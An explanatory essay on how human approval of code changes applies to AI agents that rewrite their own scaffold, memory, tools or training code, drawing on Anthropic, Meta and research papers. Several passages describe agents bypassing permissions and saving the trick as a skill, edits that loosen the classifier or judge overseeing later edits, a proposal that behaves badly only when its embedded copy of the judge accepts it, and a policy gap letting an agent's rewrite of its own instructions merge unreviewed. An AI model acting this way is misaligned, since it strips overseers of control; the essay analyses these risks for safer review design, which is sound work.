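# Human review of AI systems that rewrite their own code, and how to audit the code they produce

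## How AI systems change their own code, and what code review is for

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own code, instructions, tools or memory. Most systems that do this today are agents. An agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and lets it act on a computer until it finishes. The model itself only turns text into more text and keeps nothing between calls. An ordinary program around it, called the agent scaffold or harness, supplies the instructions, stores the memory, runs the tools and decides when to call the model again.

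*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) defines an agent as a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) plus its scaffold, and counts a change as self-improvement only if it outlasts the current task. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) makes the same distinction. An agent that fixes a bug in its draft has improved a piece of work. If it then adds "always run the tests before answering" to its standing instructions, it has modified itself.

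A scaffold is ordinary code, and language models now write ordinary code well, so an agent can edit its own scaffold like any other program. Software companies already used code review to decide which edits to accept, with someone other than the author checking each change first. The number of edits now strains that process. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes entering the main code repository each day at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At that rate, somebody has to decide which changes need a person's approval.

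### From proposal to revert

An AI agent's web-search tool might time out after ten seconds, causing searches to fail on slow sites. The agent sees these failures in its logs and decides to raise the limit to thirty seconds. It edits a separate copy of the code, runs the tests and submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes for others to check before they are merged into the main codebase. Reviewers see a diff, which shows the deleted lines and their replacements.

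Automatic checks usually run first. These programs examine every pull request and can block it without a person. A build checks whether the software still assembles, a linter flags common mistakes, and tests run the code on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. Tests are mainly meant to catch regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it.

An AI reviewer, a language model that looks for faults in a proposed change and reports them, may also read the diff. The effect of its findings varies, even within one company. Wang reports that an unresolved finding blocks the change on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's teaching material *AI in the PR review loop* describes an arrangement in which findings neither approve nor block a change by themselves, and the owner of the affected code must still approve it.

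That consent is human approval, meaning a named person's recorded agreement to the change before it takes effect. Someone can approve two thousand lines in ten seconds without reading them, and the record will look the same as if they had studied them for an afternoon. The diff also tends to change during review. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) lists what typically happens once a pull request is open: checks fail, a reviewer leaves six comments, and someone else's change conflicts with this one. On the Claude Code team, an agent commonly does the follow-up work, so the merged version may differ from the one a colleague first read.

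Merging a change means accepting it into the main codebase. Busy projects use a merge queue before this step. The queue reruns the checks on the newest version of the code with the change applied, because two edits can each pass alone but fail together. Release comes later, often in stages. Engineers may put the new behaviour behind a flag, a switch that turns it on or off without new code, and try it with the company's staff before customers get it.

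Suppose the thirty-second limit now makes the agent hang at busy hours. The engineers on duty turn off the flag or revert the change, which undoes the merge and restores the old line. Reverting doesn't undo what the system did in the meantime, which matters little for a search timeout but much more for a tool that deletes files.

### The two jobs of review

Wang says code review serves to find and fix faults before release and to spread understanding of the code across the team. Both purposes are older than AI agents. In 1976 the engineer Michael Fagan formalised code inspection as a line-by-line group meeting to reduce defects, and companies later replaced the meetings with lighter review through software tools. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied what this lighter review achieved at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed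 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

The programmers' most common reason for reviewing code was to find defects, which 44% ranked first. But only 14% of review comments concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. Twice as many (29%) suggested tidier or clearer ways to write code that already worked, and the next largest group was questions and answers about the purpose of a change. All but one of the interviewees also described review as a way to learn, although the planned interview questions didn't cover learning.

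The number of comments is a limited measure of a review's value. One comment that prevents a security hole may matter as much as fifty about variable names, and people seldom write down that they have learned something. A more useful result is that catching defects and learning about the code depend on each other. Programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and 82% said that reviewers who already knew the files gave different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. A team that stops reading its code may therefore be worse at catching defects some months later, when it does need to read it.

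Machines can take over part of the fault-finding, but spreading understanding is harder to hand over, because people learn nothing from a fault that one program finds and another fixes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. The claim is fairly modest, because one person rarely understands all of a large program anyway. For each part, a team needs someone who understands it, and preferably a second person for when the first leaves.

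### What a system can change about itself

People can review changes to code in a shared repository through pull requests and revert them later. Much of what an agent can change about itself is outside that repository, and how easily a person can read or undo a change varies a good deal between layers of the system.

| Layer | Example of a change | Can a person read it? | Can a person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
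| Instructions | The agent rewrites the file that describes its role | Yes, in plain language | Yes, by restoring the old file |
| Memory | It stores a note that a user likes quick answers | The note, yes; its influence on later behaviour, only partly | Partly, since later notes and actions may have followed from it |
| Tools | It installs or writes a program that reads spreadsheets | Yes, where the source code is available | Usually, apart from what the tool has already done |
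| Scaffold program | It raises a time limit or adds a checking step | Yes, as a diff | Yes, by a revert |
| Training code | It speeds up the program that trains the next model | The code, yes; the effect on the model, no | The code, yes; a finished model needs retraining |
| Model weights | It trains itself further on its own transcripts | No | Only by going back to a saved copy |

Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that the layers of an agent that people can inspect most easily are not the ones that most affect its behaviour. Tallam gives a rough score for how hard a layer is to govern by multiplying how often it changes, how strongly it affects everything else and how irreversible its changes are, then dividing by how visible it is. With Tallam's illustrative values, an agent's self-description scores 0.02, its memory 0.61 and its weights 0.90, even though the self-description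 changes most often. Tallam more or less acknowledges that these values are guesses, so only the ordering should be taken seriously.

A small experiment in the same paper shows that restoring a file may not fully restore an agent's behaviour. Tallam started with an agent whose instructions called for careful, hedged reasoning, replaced them with instructions to be brief and decisive, and let the agent build up memories under the new version. Tallam then restored the original instructions but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers to five awkward problems, such as whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete data. The decisiveness score was 2.0 under the original instructions, 7.0 after the edit with memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift remained. With only five problems and one family of models, the experiment shows that this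 can happen but not how common it is.

Editing an agent's weights changes the model itself rather than the instructions it reads, and nobody can tell what such a change will do by reading through billions of numbers. Engineers can save a copy of the weights beforehand and restore it later, but this discards the good changes along with the bad.

Training code falls between the two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a standing test in which Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. An engineer could read any of those rewrites line by line but could not tell from the code alone whether a model trained with the faster version would behave differently in some way that the checks miss.

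Liu and colleagues identify one further target, which they call the "improver": the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise separates changes to an answer, to a reusable component, and to the mechanism that generates later changes. In a software project, that mechanism includes the tests and the approval rules. An agent that edits them alters how its own later edits are tested and approved, even though the diff may show only a small change, such as a new time limit.

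### Whose self

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what exactly the "self" in "self-improvement" is. People use the term loosely, for at least three different arrangements.

In the most literal form of self-modification, a running system edits itself. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a coding agent to messaging apps and keeps it running between conversations. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes OpenClaw agents that install tools as they need them. Each agent also has a plain-text file describing its character. Under OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the agent should update this file as it learns and tell the user after it does, which is a weaker check than asking for approval. Another example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent that rewrites its own Python code, described in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

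A model can also write the product it runs in. According to Wang, Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the scaffold through which programmers use Claude. The edits go into the source code, and no copy of Claude runs in the changed version until the edits are merged and released.

A model can also help build its successor. According to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's engineers used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. People and other programs do much of the work in such a process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that researchers, agents and automated evaluators can together make improvements that lead to further improvements, without any single AI rewriting itself.

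People can intervene at different points in each of these arrangements. An agent that edits its own instruction file may act on the new text in its next session unless someone has built in a stop. Product code has to be merged, and the merge is a natural point to ask for a person's approval. Building a successor takes weeks or months and has many such points, but the result is a set of weights, so reviewers can learn only part of what they want to know from the code.

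### Code that people can read and code that people can change

Interpretability of code is how easily a competent reader can say what the code does and why it works. (Researchers also use the word for the separate study of a neural network's internals.) Maintainability is how easily and safely people can later correct, extend or adapt the code. Anthropic combines the two when it defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build upon. Code often has both qualities, but it can have one without the other, as a calendar program can show.

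The program needs the number of days in month `m` of an ordinary year. One way to get it is this line of Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division and `//` rounds a division down:

`28 + (m + m//8) % 2 + 2 % m + 2 * (1//m)`

A one-line formula for the number of days in a month can be correct for all twelve months even though hardly anyone could say why without working through it on paper. It is still easy to maintain if it sits in one function with one test for each month. When the program has to handle leap years, a developer replaces the line with a plain table and a rule for February, runs the twelve tests and adds a thirteenth. Every part of the program that calls the function gets the correction.

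Suppose the author had written the plain table of month lengths from the start (31, 28, 31 and so on) and pasted it into forty files. The table would be easy to read, but adding leap years would take forty edits, and if the developer missed one file, it would handle 29 February differently from the rest of the program. Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt because they make later changes take more work.

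The opaque formula was harmless because it was one line long and easy to replace. It is much less clear whether opaque code would be harmless in a few thousand lines that an automated search produced, or in a whole codebase that agents have been editing for a year.

### Three answers

A technical paper that Salvaggio quotes treats every improvement loop as a bet that some signal can stand in for human judgment. People who design such loops disagree about how much human judgment to replace. *CARE* (2026), which presents a self-improving customer-service system, repeats a common division into loops where a person reviews each update, loops where updates run automatically under human oversight, and loops where no person takes part. The dispute over code has three main positions. The first is that a named person should approve every change a system makes to itself before the change takes effect.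 The second is to scale approval to risk, so that people decide on changes that could do serious damage and automatic checks cover the rest. The third is to stop relying on code reading as the safeguard and judge the system by how it behaves, using tests, monitoring in use and a fast way to undo mistakes.

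## The case for a person approving every change a system makes to itself

In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on several "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* allows an AI to copy or improve itself, or to create new systems of similar or greater ability, only with "explicit human approval and assistance". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

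The rule has no exception for small improvements, so read literally, it covers an agent that raises its own search timeout from ten seconds to thirty. The signatories probably had larger changes in mind, but there is a serious argument for the literal reading. Anyone making that argument has to explain why a ten-line edit that an AI system makes to itself deserves more suspicion than one it makes to somebody's accounting software.

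### Faults that affect the next change

A bug in an agent's own scaffold can produce further bugs and weaken the check that would have caught them, whereas a bug in accounting software produces wrong accounts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of the risks, illustrates this with two coding agents that each bypass a permission to get past an obstacle. One keeps nothing from the episode, but the other saves the trick as a reusable skill, scores well with it and uses it again. A model later trained on the second agent's work may learn to do the same.

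Removing the security check from the procedure that decides which skills to keep would be worse than adding one bad skill, because the agent's change can affect every skill added afterwards, not just the tasks that use one skill. Tests written for the old procedure may not cover what the new one lets in.

Gong and colleagues propose measuring the harm from the judging step alone as the average risk of the changes a system accepts minus the average risk of the changes it considered. Suppose two equally likely proposals lead to harmful actions in 10% and 30% of cases, an average of 20%. A judge that always picks the second, perhaps because it finishes more tasks, adds ten percentage points of risk. An agent that edits its own judge can therefore become more dangerous even if its proposals are no worse than before.

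*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no automatic judge of proposed updates can be perfect in the general case. The judge in the proof is a program that must always finish and must accept or reject each update. If proposals can be any program, including programs that refer to themselves, no such judge can both reject every non-improvement and accept every real improvement. For example, a proposal could contain a copy of the judge, run that copy on its own code, and then behave badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject". Hiding the judge from the proposer doesn't remove the limit.

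The paper lists occasional human checks among the remedies, along with timeouts, sandboxes and restrictions on what an update may contain. But the proof supports human approval less than it first seems to. A judge that rejects everything never lets in a bad change, so an automatic judge can be safe if its owners accept losing some good changes. People also have to decide in finite time, and nothing in the proof suggests that they make fewer mistakes than an automatic judge.

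### The ratchet

Tallam's *Layered Mutability* uses the ratchet argument to explain why reverting a bad change may come too late, although engineers often cite the ability to revert in answer to such worries.

Suppose an agent edits its instruction file. The new instructions change what it notices, and so what it stores in memory. Those memories then shape its later answers and, if anyone trains the model on its own transcripts, its weights. Restoring the old file doesn't remove the memories, so the agent still behaves partly as if the edit were in place. These effects accumulate the longer the edit stands, which is why Tallam treats slow review as a risk in itself.

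In Tallam's experiment with the careful agent that became decisive, the memories came from messages in which a user complained that the team hated long analysis and asked the agent to compress any uncertainty. After the original instruction file was restored, the agent kept most of its decisiveness, so its answers no longer matched its instructions. A second model's score for that match fell from 7.0 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Anyone who checked on the agent by opening the instruction file would have seen the original text and wrongly concluded that the agent was following it.

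A follow-up is harder to interpret. Tallam ran ten new tasks on small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, this time measuring how far each answer's meaning was from the original agent's. After the restoration, the distance was about 0.15 for both models. Agents with the edited file and no memories had moved about as far (0.15 and 0.13), so restoring the file while keeping the memories brought the answers almost no closer to the original agent's. But the memories in this test were fifty generic technical questions and answers unrelated to decisiveness, and Tallam concedes that any extra text might change the answers by that much.

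An obvious remedy is to restore the memory along with the file. Tallam notes that an agent with its old instructions and an empty memory sends the model the same input as before the edit, so its behaviour returns to normal more or less by definition. For an agent made of text files, the ratchet is therefore mostly an argument for keeping complete snapshots, although restoring one discards anything useful the agent has learned since. The ratchet is a stronger argument for human approval when the effects have left the system, for instance because other agents have copied the skill or a successor model has trained on the transcripts. Gong and colleagues point out that engineers must then trace everything that descended from the bad change and quarantine or recheck it, and that gaps in the records limit how sure they can be that they have finished.

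Approval in advance avoids this cleanup because the agent never works under the bad instructions, which is probably the best reason to prefer it to a fast revert. Under the ratchet argument, though, approving each edit is not enough. Tallam expects trouble mainly from reasonable updates that add up to something nobody authorised, and a reviewer who looks at one edit at a time would pass every one of them. Tallam proposes comparing the agent's behaviour with a saved baseline at intervals, and reviewing as often as the deepest changing layer changes. Under that rule, an agent that writes memories all day would need someone to review them all day.

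### Who proposes and who approves

Gong and colleagues want the authority to approve lasting changes to an AI system kept separate from the ability to propose them, much as banks don't usually let the clerk who requests a large payment also release it. They recommend tests that the proposer can't see, checking in isolation, and outside control over the final commit. They treat a passed test as evidence for a decision that someone or something else still has to make. They also warn that a different checker isn't necessarily independent, since two evaluators can share the same blind spots. For changes to the judging or updating machinery, they set a stricter condition, that the change must not be able to modify or replace the authority that approves it.

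This doesn't require a human approver, and Gong and colleagues never add that condition. Several designs separate proposing a change from approving it with little or no human involvement. In *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* (2026), a program obtains a copy of its own definition, computes a modified version and submits it to a separate governance step, which either a person or another program could carry out. That step inspects the new version's structure and, if it approves the change, records the difference and the evidence for it. The worked example is a text classifier that proposes a stronger language model for itself whenever its confidence drops below 0.7.

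*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness and can also propose new evaluators, the programs that score its work. Normally a new evaluator does nothing until a person approves it. In autonomous mode, three checks replace the person: a calibration on cases with known answers, an adversarial audit that looks for ways to cheat, and a blind re-check of the final result. A fixed core rejects any edit that alters even one byte of its own files. Even with this strict separation, the hidden tests were only as good as the verifiers that the human operator had written, and two of those verifiers could be exploited for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. Because the faulty verifiers were a person's work, requiring a person's approval would not obviously have caught the problem sooner.

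A human approver is harder to avoid when the change is to the approval process itself. If a program approves the agent's edits, something has to approve edits to that program. Engineers can freeze the approving program, as they did with the core of *Infinity Machine*, but sooner or later somebody will want to improve it. The separation argument therefore makes a good case for human control over the approval rules. For other changes, it only shows the need for an approver that the proposer can't influence.

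*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system that may tighten its own policy without approval but needs a person to merge any change that loosens it. A program determines the direction of each change from the rules themselves, not from the proposer's claims. In one case the system lowered a notification cutoff from 0.80 to 0.59, which counted as tightening, so the change took effect without a person's approval. This works because the system can edit only thresholds, blocked categories and similar rules. Edits to ordinary code are seldom so easy to classify as tighter or looser.

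### Janus Manager

Programmers made the final decision on changes proposed by self-repairing software well before language models could write software. The usual technique was genetic improvement, in which a program makes many small random edits to existing code, scores each variant with tests and builds further variants from the better ones. *Fixing Bugs in Your Sleep* (Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues, 2017) describes a system called Janus Manager that used this technique on its own code every night.

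Janus Manager was a program that more than 40 employees of a vocational rehabilitation centre in Reykjavik used to manage their clients' treatment. It had over 25,000 lines of Python, and its very small development team kept releasing new features with too little testing. From September 2016, the program tried to fix the resulting bugs each night. After the last user logged off, it read the day's error log, varied the inputs that had caused each error and turned the variations into new tests. It then tried lists of edits, fifty at a time, until one passed every test or the night ended. Each morning the developers received a report of possible fixes, which they could accept, build on or discard.

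In six months the system found and fixed 22 bugs, and the centre's cost of maintaining it fell by about half. According to the paper's table, the developers accepted 14 fixes as suggested, removed superfluous edits from four and adjusted another four by hand. Haraldsson, Brownlee and Woodward gave a more favourable count when they entered the work in a competition, with 20 fixes accepted unchanged and two that led an engineer to repair a more general fault. Both documents report 22 bugs, although one covers four months and the other six. In both counts, the developers accepted most of the fixes unchanged.

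Haraldsson and colleagues knew that their generated tests could miss a bad fix, so they relied on the developers, who knew what the software was for, to sanity-check the fixes. For example, one bug appeared when a user searched for an available meeting space without giving a time of day. The accepted fix fills in 8 a.m. The tests generated for that bug checked only that the error didn't come back, so a fix that filled in midnight would also have passed.

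Their other reason was responsibility. In the competition entry, Haraldsson and colleagues wrote that a human programmer should make the final decision and be responsible for the software's quality, and that in theory nobody can know whether an edit has fixed one bug without introducing another. If some faults will always get through, a person has to answer for them, regardless of what the law requires. A search program can't explain to a client why an appointment disappeared, and it has no incentive to be more careful next time.

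According to *Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020* (2020), all the genetic-improvement systems then in use, including Facebook's SapFix, required a person to accept the changes. Reviewing Janus Manager's changes took little effort, because it produced less than one fix a week and no accepted fix contained more than four edits. This case shows that approving every change can work at that pace, but current coding agents are much faster.

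### The critics of full autonomy

Recent public debate is mostly about AI systems that build their own successors. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, still under human supervision. Elon Musk had said in March that people at xAI were "gradually getting less and less in the loop", and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027.

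Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He is mainly concerned about speed, because AI works much faster than people do and research accelerates as AI takes over more of it. Requiring human approval of every change would slow the process even if the approvers never found a fault, because the system would have to wait for their answers. But Aguirre objects to the whole undertaking, and approval of each step probably would not satisfy him.

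The developers quoted in the same story are more guarded. OpenAI had written that whether to proceed must depend on "our ability to preserve human control", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI had argued in 2025 for systems that stay within limits and don't have high degrees of autonomy. Neither statement commits a company to having a person approve each change. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was calmer, telling the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He's right, and this makes a blanket rule harder to defend, because the rule would have allowed all of that work as long as a person approved each change.

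### Approving what nobody understands

The approver's click is the weak point of this position. If the approver doesn't understand a change, approving it only adds a name to the record. Even a careful reviewer can't work out by reading how a change to memory or weights will affect later behaviour. Approval without understanding may even do harm, if colleagues see the signature and check less carefully. How often reviewers really read what they approve is an empirical question, but the objection would hold even if they all tried.

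Defenders of the rule can answer that a person doesn't need to understand a change to refuse it. "I can't tell what this does" is a good reason to say no, and it puts the burden on the proposer to explain the change or make it smaller. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* describes a mechanical version of this. The system must predict what each policy change will do to a set of recorded cases, and the change fails if the prediction doesn't match the measured result. A human approver could ask for a similar prediction in plain words before agreeing and check it a week later, which would make approval much more than a formality without requiring the approver to read every line.

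Naming an owner for each change gives that person a reason to ask questions before approving it. It also lets the engineers on duty know whom to call if the agent starts to hang at busy hours. This is fair only if the owner has time to review the change and the authority to reject it. Otherwise, the owner will be blamed for problems they had no real chance to prevent.

Time is the harder of the two to supply. In September 2026, 30,000 changes entered Anthropic's main repository each day. Not all of them were changes by Claude to its own scaffold, but the figure gives a sense of scale. One minute is about enough to decide whether a change needs an hour of review, and spending even that minute on every change would take 500 hours a day, the full working time of more than sixty people.

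## The case for human approval scaled to risk

Even a brief look at every code change would take 500 hours a day, so somebody has to decide which changes people can skip. Wang says a team wants to know what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it, and that whether a person read the code is an imprecise proxy for this. A spellchecker may be enough for a new label in a settings menu, while code that charges customers may need review by two engineers who know it well.

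Other companies besides Anthropic have this problem. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes engineers who use a coding agent to open as many as ten pull requests a day, while their colleagues read no faster than before.

Supporters also argue that unnecessary approval requests make the necessary ones less useful. By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But if attention does fade, requiring a person to approve every change weakens the check on the few dangerous ones.

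### When a review is worth the time

Wang counts two kinds of human time: the hours people spend reviewing and the hours they spend fixing what bad code breaks. On that accounting, a review pays for itself when

`p × q × C > t`

where `p` is the chance that the change is still faulty after the automatic checks, `q` is the chance that a reviewer spots the fault, `C` is the number of hours the fault would cost and `t` is the length of the review.

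Suppose 1% of changes are still faulty, and a fifteen-minute review finds one in four of those faults. If a billing fault takes 200 hours to clean up, the review saves half an hour on average and is worth doing. If a fault in a help page takes one hour to fix, the review saves an average of nine seconds. These numbers are made up, but the gap is so wide that rough estimates would usually be enough to decide which changes to review.

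Much of the disagreement with the approve-everything position is about `q`. Anyone who thinks reviewers catch most of what machines miss will want a person to review nearly every change. The formula also leaves out review's other purpose, spreading understanding of the code. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* lists three things that should determine how deep a review goes: the damage if the code breaks, how long the code will live, and how many people need to understand it. A harmless change to code that ten people will maintain for years may deserve a human reader even if it's certainly correct.

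### A change to Claude Code, layer by layer

Claude writes most of Claude Code, so when the team reviews code, it is mostly reviewing a model's edits to its own scaffold. For example, an engineer might ask Claude to raise the time limit on web searches.

Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter and shows the output. A second agent then reads the diff without seeing the conversation that produced it. Once the pull request is open, the required automatic checks run on every platform the product supports, and any failure blocks the merge.

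Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each reported bug. The code's author sees only the reports that pass the vote, ranked by severity. Voting reduces false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that all the first agents missed. Another pass looks only for security problems, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. All of these agents are Claude. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) calls this the main gap in the process because copies of one model may share blind spots.

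Next, a classifier, a model that sorts changes into categories, determines whether the change needs no human approver, one or two. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Changes to some parts of the code always need human approval, regardless of the classifier's result. According to paddo, these parts include billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automatic checks. The usual remedies work badly there because reverting a billing change doesn't refund anyone, a broken updater may be unable to deliver its own fix, and an edit to the configuration files could turn off the checks.

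The longer time limit would probably need at most one approver. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. For code that Claude wrote, the author may be the engineer who asked for it, so a change can have a named human approver but no independent human reviewer. According to Anthropic's teaching material, the remaining human task is to judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable.

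After a change goes through the merge queue, Anthropic's own staff usually try it behind a flag. It then goes to customers on the "latest" version of the product, and later to those on the "stable" version. The change's author and the engineers on duty watch for problems, and they can switch off the flag, write another fix or revert the change.

Wang expects every layer to miss some faults and relies on the layers together to catch them. How well this works depends on whether the layers miss different faults. Three layers that each miss one fault in five will together miss one in 125 if their misses are independent, but one in five if they all miss the same faults.

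### Twice the merges, fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's repository more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If both figures are near those minimums, the team still reverted about 20% more pull requests, because it merged twice as many and reverted them at 60% of the old rate.

These are good results, but Anthropic sells the tools it is describing, and there was no comparison group. Several other things also changed that summer. Anthropic's models improved. The work may also have shifted towards small, safe fixes, since by July 65% of the product engineers' merged pull requests came from a version of Claude that works in the team's Slack channels and can propose fixes for reported bugs by itself. The revert rate also leaves out faults that engineers fix by switching off a flag or making another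 change. The team tracks incidents too, which helps, but neither measure includes faults that nobody has noticed yet.

The much larger growth in daily changes at Anthropic, twelvefold from May to September, was in a different repository, the monorepo that most of the company shares. It supports the premise that people can't read every change, but it isn't evidence that this review process works. It also doesn't mean that twelve times as much useful work was done, since an agent that splits one job into ten pull requests raises the count without doing more.

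### More than fifty rounds overnight

One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night. Each fix creates a new diff to review, which can contain new faults. paddo, who runs a similar loop, had a change to refund code where every round found more bugs, and the previous round's fixes may have caused some of them. The Claude Code team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. That seems right, because a change that two agents can't settle in three rounds is probably riskier than it first looked.

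InfoQ also highlights a case in which the AI reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Finding old bugs is useful, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to merge the new code. Where open findings block merging, an old bug elsewhere in the code could also delay a harmless change.

Companies that use the public version of the reviewer can limit how often it runs. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the product's documentation, they can have it review a pull request once when it opens, after every update, or only on request. Reviewing every update costs the most.

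### What people still read

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, held in July, Willison (2026) asked Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar whether a person reviews every line of code. Wu said that a code owner, an engineer responsible for the part being changed, always reviews critical changes to the core of Claude Code by hand, but that Claude increasingly does the whole review for changes to the product's "outer layers".

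A code owner must also approve any edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every session. Changing a few words there can change what Claude does in every customer's session, so the number of changed lines would be a poor guide to risk. For example, Wu described an instruction to always verify front-end changes, which the team reworded after it turned out to be wrong for some quick fixes.

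The team took more than six months to hand over review of the outer layers. At first, people reviewed everything alongside the AI reviewer. When the AI seemed to be catching all the issues in a set of files, the team stopped requiring human review of them. Wu put the catch rate for such files at 100%, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many issues there were. A reviewer that catches nine issues in ten would still catch thirty in a row about 4% of the time. Once people stop reading those files, the team can no longer compare the AI's reviews with theirs, and it learns of missed issues mainly from incidents.

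The cloud company Vercel introduced its classifier in a similar way, as described in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The classifier first ran without affecting anything while engineers spent about three weeks adjusting its prompt. It then posted its ratings on pull requests, with a button for reporting mistakes. It started approving low-risk changes only after that, and high-risk changes still needed human review.

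Anthropic has also scaled human approval to risk before any code exists. Its security staff used to review planned launches. Once they trusted Claude's risk assessments, they let teams approve their own launches if Claude rated the risk low enough.

Wu also said the team is trying to move towards a world where people don't need to be in the loop, so for the team, risk tiers may be a step towards dropping human approval. Other defenders of the position would always require human approval for some changes. They would need a reason that still holds when the AI reviewer gets better, such as responsibility or keeping control of the approval rules.

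### Risk scores at Meta

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe the same approach in more detail in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. They report that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase, and that the share of changes reviewed within a day was falling. Meta's system, RADAR, approves and merges some changes without a human reviewer.

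The human review required depends first on where a change came from. A program that makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, such as renaming a function, can get approval once for all its edits. An AI agent working from a stored set of instructions, called a runbook, can skip human review only if the runbook has caused no production incidents and had few reverts and few rejections by people over the previous 60 days. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

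A statistical model then predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident. To skip human review, a change must score among the safest 50% if it comes from a runbook with a strong record, the safest 20% if it comes from another AI source, and, by default, the safest 5% if a human wrote it. Finally, a language model reads the code and must put every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If the change fails any check, it goes to a person. Changes by AI agents that pass still wait before merging so that someone can object.

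RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Its changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. Most of that difference may come from selection, because RADAR handles changes that Meta already expects to be safe. In an example Adams and colleagues give of how the risk score might perform, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes would catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so their incident rate would be less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's even without review.

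Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted. A fairer test would send a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers and compare the results. A footnote gives more direct evidence of whether human review would have helped. Experts went through the incidents by hand and, if the terse wording means what it seems to, judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. For those changes `q` was about zero, and human review would have taken time without preventing the incidents.

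### When the system can change the classifier

If the classifier puts a dangerous change in the lowest tier, the change merges before any person sees it. The classifier is also software, and Claude helps to write most software at Anthropic. An edit that made the classifier slightly more lenient would reduce the scrutiny of every later edit. Gong and colleagues set a condition for changes to the system that does the judging because of this danger.

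The problem now reaches well beyond one team. When Anthropic announced its AI reviewer in March 2026, it left approval to people (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Claude Ship* (2026), GitHub began letting its Copilot assistant approve pull requests in September, and Anthropic followed in November. With Anthropic's new tool, a company writes a policy file that lists parts of its code, how many people must approve changes to each, and where Claude may approve.

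Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation describes two protections against pull requests that would weaken the rules for their own approval. First, the tool reads the policy from the main codebase, so a pull request that loosens a rule still has to satisfy the old version. Second, the tool always requests human review when a change touches the policy file or the folder that holds the classifiers. When several rules match, the tool applies the strictest.

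*Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) identifies a serious gap in that list, which leaves out `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, the files that hold an agent's standing instructions, and the folder that configures automatic checks on GitHub. The first starter policy in the setup guide requires only one person once Claude's review passes, and the pull request's author counts as that person. Under that policy, an agent's rewrite of its own instructions could merge without any other person looking at it. A company that knows about the gap can close it with one extra rule.

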